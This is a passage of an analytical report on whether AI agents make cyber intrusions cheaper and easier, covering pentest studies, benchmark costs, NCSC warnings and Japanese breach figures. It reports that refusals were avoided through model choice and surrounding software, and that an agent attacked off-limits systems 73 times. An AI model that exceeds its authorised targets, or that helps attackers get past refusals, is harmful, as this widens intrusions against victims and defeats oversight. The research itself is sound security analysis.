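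Competitions are a better way to study skill, although their problems are artificial. In a capture-the-flag contest, entrants break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on one such contest. Entrants who knew little about these contests but a lot about using AI scored competitively, while those with moderate contest experience who were new to AI solved few challenges. Knowing how to direct a model can partly make up for not knowing how to hack. The entrants also thought AI was less useful after trying it than they had before.

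*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one novice more closely. The main subject, who was also the researcher, had a background in systems engineering but had never hacked anything. Using an AI framework that was new to them, they solved four of five challenges. Only one of the four human entrants in the comparison had solved the remaining challenge. The experiment shows that such a result is possible, but one engineer who is motivated to make it work is not enough to tell how an average novice would do.

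In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the growing risk to the use of AI "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". Agents will increase the number of attackers if they mainly help beginners, or the number of victims each attacker reaches if they mainly help experts. CyberXero could be an example of either, and the open directory doesn't show which.

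### Experienced testers with and without an agent

The best direct comparison comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*. They recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience, paired them mainly by that experience, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use an agent. Participants each had eight hours and an identical copy of a practice network. They started with one address and a list of what they were allowed to attack. At first they could reach only the outer part of the network, and the internal systems were behind a firewall.

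The agent was Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. The researchers chose this combination partly because refusals rarely interrupted authorised tests. They also ran the agent once alone, under the same conditions.

| Measure | 20 people with the agent | 20 people without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
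| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Made a finding on an internal system | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Tried to attack something off limits | 15 people | 2 people | Yes, 73 times |

A finding here is a separate weakness that the tester demonstrated. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had more findings and a higher score. But the best individual result came from someone working without AI, so the agent raised typical performance more than top performance.

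Each participant received about $150, and the model cost roughly 5% of that. If the payment is taken as the price of labour, a valid finding cost about $27 without the agent and $10 with it. Reaching the internal network cost $1,000 per success without the agent (three successes in twenty attempts at $150) and about $242 with it (13 in twenty attempts at $157.50). By that measure the agent made deep entry about four times cheaper, almost entirely by raising the success rate, s.

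These prices are low because $150 is a modest fee for a day's skilled work. At a higher wage, the model's bill would be an even smaller share of the total, and the ratio between the two groups would stay nearly the same. The ratio is uncertain because the group without AI had only three successes, and one or two more would have changed it considerably.

Working alone, the agent produced 22 findings but made no progress on the internal network. It stayed on one web application, where the weaknesses it found led no further. One participant started on the same application, saw that progress had stalled and sent the agent to a different one, which gave access to the internal network. The agent told another participant that it had run out of options, but the participant asked it to search more widely and got in. A third participant stopped after the agent reached a similar conclusion.

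Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 such interventions by the 20 people, an average of 57 each, or one every eight or nine minutes. The most common kind was telling the agent what to do next. This looks a lot like the supervision investigators have found in criminal cases, where operators also sent their agents dozens of instructions for each victim.

The agent also made its users' attacks more alike. Of the 13 agent users who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same web application. Two of the people without AI used a different route, and none of the agent's users succeeded with it. If many criminals use the same model, defenders could stop a lot of them by closing the routes it tends to use.

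The group with the agent made 505 attempts on forbidden systems, most of them by four people, while the other group made eight. A criminal would not be breaking any agreement by making such attempts, but they suggest how an agent behaves when nobody checks each step. A victim is more likely to notice an agent that tries everything it can reach.

The study's results apply better to an experienced broker than to a beginner, because 38 of the 40 participants had at least established hands-on experience. The study also covers only one network, one model and one working day. None of the participants had to hide from the police, find a buyer or choose a victim.

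### What an attack costs in tests

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a real network instead of a practice one. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, came second, ahead of nine of the ten people.

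The version of ARTEMIS that came second in this study used a mixture of models and cost $944, or $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 an hour for a professional. A cheaper version, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, cost $291 for 16 hours, or about $18 an hour, and finished in the middle of the ranking. The second place and the $18 rate are often reported together, although they belong to different versions.

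By a rough estimate, the agents still cost less per valid finding. Over the ten hours that counted, each valid finding cost about $30 with the cheap version and $66 with the better one. The professionals averaged about seven valid findings, or $87 per finding at $60 an hour. These figures don't account for how serious or difficult each finding was, or for the time needed to discard false reports, which made up 45% of the cheap version's submissions and 18% of the better one's.

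Claude Code also took part but found nothing because it refused the task. ARTEMIS used some of the same Claude models and met no refusals, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to the surrounding software and instructions. A refusal reduces s to zero if the attacker gives up, but adds only a little labour if the attacker finds another way to ask.

A benchmark by the security company Ridge Security also focused mainly on the software around the model. According to ReversingLabs' *Why the smartest LLMs are not-so-smart pen testers*, Ridge connected eight AI models to its own attack-testing system and ran 96 tests on deliberately vulnerable targets.

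| Model | Coverage | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 77% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | $217 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | About $5.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Not given | $2.32 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cost 40 times as much per run as Gemini 3 Flash for 11 percentage points more coverage. An attacker with thousands of targets would usually do better with the cheaper model, but one targeting a single energy company might be willing to pay $217. Ridge sells the kind of system it found to matter most, so its conclusion needs independent confirmation. The benchmark had no human participants, so it compares models but doesn't measure what they add to a person's work.

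ReversingLabs quotes Rogier Fischer, head of the security company Hadrian, who recommends measuring the cost of each validated finding instead of ranking models. This is the same idea as dividing by s. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) applies a similar measure to an agent called PentestGPT v2. A full attack on a practice company network cost about $28.50 and took over four of its five machines, or roughly $7 per machine taken over. The agent made more model calls on this network than earlier agents had, but it succeeded so much more often that each success cost less. In a separate competition, it solved all eight easy and medium problems but neither of the two hardest.

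*PentestChain* (2026) cites an older experiment in which an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws for $3.52 per run, about 2.8 times cheaper than human labour. Model prices have fallen since. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning models, whose price dropped from $60 to $8 per million units of output text within five months of 2025. But agents use more text as they take on longer tasks, so the cost of an attack falls more slowly than the price per unit.

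These sums aren't comparable to the price of a professional test, which *Shell or Nothing* (2025) puts at $10,000 to $20,000, because a client pays for a careful search, a reliable report and someone to take responsibility, while a broker needs only one way in. *Shell or Nothing* also argues that the usual benchmarks overestimate how well agents do against real systems. The $7 per machine excludes the cost of finding a suitable victim, running servers to hide the attacker's location and selling the access.

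The strongest AI models have meanwhile become more capable. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, even though the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The agent in Yu and colleagues' study failed to get inside a network by itself, but that failure therefore reflects one inexpensive model and one setup, not a general limit on what AI can do by the end of 2026. However, criminals may not have the strongest models, and the test result doesn't show what a solution cost.

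### National incident figures

If intrusion has become cheaper, we would expect more of it. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent frameworks, which are ready-made systems for running AI agents as attackers. The NCSC names six of these frameworks, including PentAGI, the second AI system in CyberXero's setup.

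The NCSC says these frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers working without them, and cost little to run at scale. It attributes the low cost to their wide availability, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It also says that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The frameworks are noisy and so fairly easy to detect, although the agency warns that later ones may be quieter.

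This closely matches the idea that agents lower the cost of known methods. But it is the judgement of officials who see many incidents, and Martin gives no count of attacks or estimate of cost to support it.

Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote that software makers were finding far more flaws, but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if many attackers have simply changed tools, since attacks that use AI can then multiply while total exploitation grows slowly. The reports from September and October may also have taken time to reach the people who write such assessments.

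Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives Japan's published counts of unauthorised access that businesses reported to the country's privacy regulator.

| Period | Reports | Average |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 105 a month |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 192 a month |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 a day |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 a day |

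The daily rate of reports in October was about five times that of September. Reports had already almost doubled between the previous year and the spring and summer of 2026. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, says AI tools powered many of the attacks.

The figure of 260 million affected people in Japan is about twice the population because the regulator counts a person once for each breach that includes their data. Six incidents each affected more than 10 million people. The counts exclude financial and telecommunications companies, so the total could be higher.

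### Why more attacks need not mean cheaper attacks

The Japanese figures count reports, which can come long after the break-in. A company that reads about other breaches may check its own systems and discover an intrusion from July. Publicity can also persuade businesses to report incidents they would once have kept quiet about. Both would produce a sudden rise in October even if attacks had not increased, though they seem unlikely to explain a fivefold increase by themselves.

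One attack can also lead to many reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (6 December 2026) points to one way this could happen. If an intruder breaks into a supplier that holds data for 50 companies, and each company files its own report, the regulator receives 50 reports of a single intrusion. The number of reports could therefore rise without any change in the cost per attack.

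New flaws could also explain a rise in attacks. After a flaw such as wp2shell becomes public, attacks increase with or without agents, because many sites have the same known weakness. AI may have contributed indirectly, since researchers now use it to find flaws. According to the NCSC, the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Criminals don't need AI to attack owners who fall behind on such fixes. Any resulting rise in attacks would be an effect of AI, but not of criminals using coding agents.

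The number of attackers can also change for other reasons, such as a war, a gang splitting into several smaller ones, or higher prices for stolen data. And attacks can become cheaper without becoming more frequent. A broker who needs half the time for each break-in can attack twice as many sites, or attack the same number and work less.

To separate AI's effect from other causes, a regulator could record whether investigators found traces of an agent in each incident, and check whether incidents without such traces also rose. If both kinds rose together, a shared cause such as a new flaw would be the more likely explanation. This method would still miss attackers who had an agent write their scripts but ran them by hand.

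### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The attackers' files, the controlled tests and the official statements are most consistent on the kind of help that agents give. CyberXero used known flaws, and the NCSC sees known weaknesses in the incidents reported to it. In the tests, a cheap model did well at trying many familiar approaches quickly. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, similarly predicts that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

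The NCSC and Amazon agree less about skill. The NCSC says the tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, while Amazon believes a hacker of limited ability used AI to break into firewalls on a scale that once needed a larger and more capable team. The disagreement depends largely on what counts as a capability. The methods may already have been available to everyone, but few people had the time and knowledge to use them against hundreds of targets in a few weeks.

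The evidence differs most on how much agents save. Yu and colleagues' figures suggest that an agent cuts the cost of a finding by a factor of nearly three, while ARTEMIS's better version cost only about a quarter less than a professional. Both results cover only the part of the job between choosing a target and profiting from it. The criminal cases cover the whole job but lack figures for hours or spending, and the national figures include neither cost nor a reliable count of the attacks that used AI.

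Prices on the criminal market would be a more direct test. If brokers spend less on each break-in, competition between them should push down the price of ordinary access. A lasting fall in the price of control over similar websites would be good evidence that supplying access had become cheaper, provided that demand had not also fallen.
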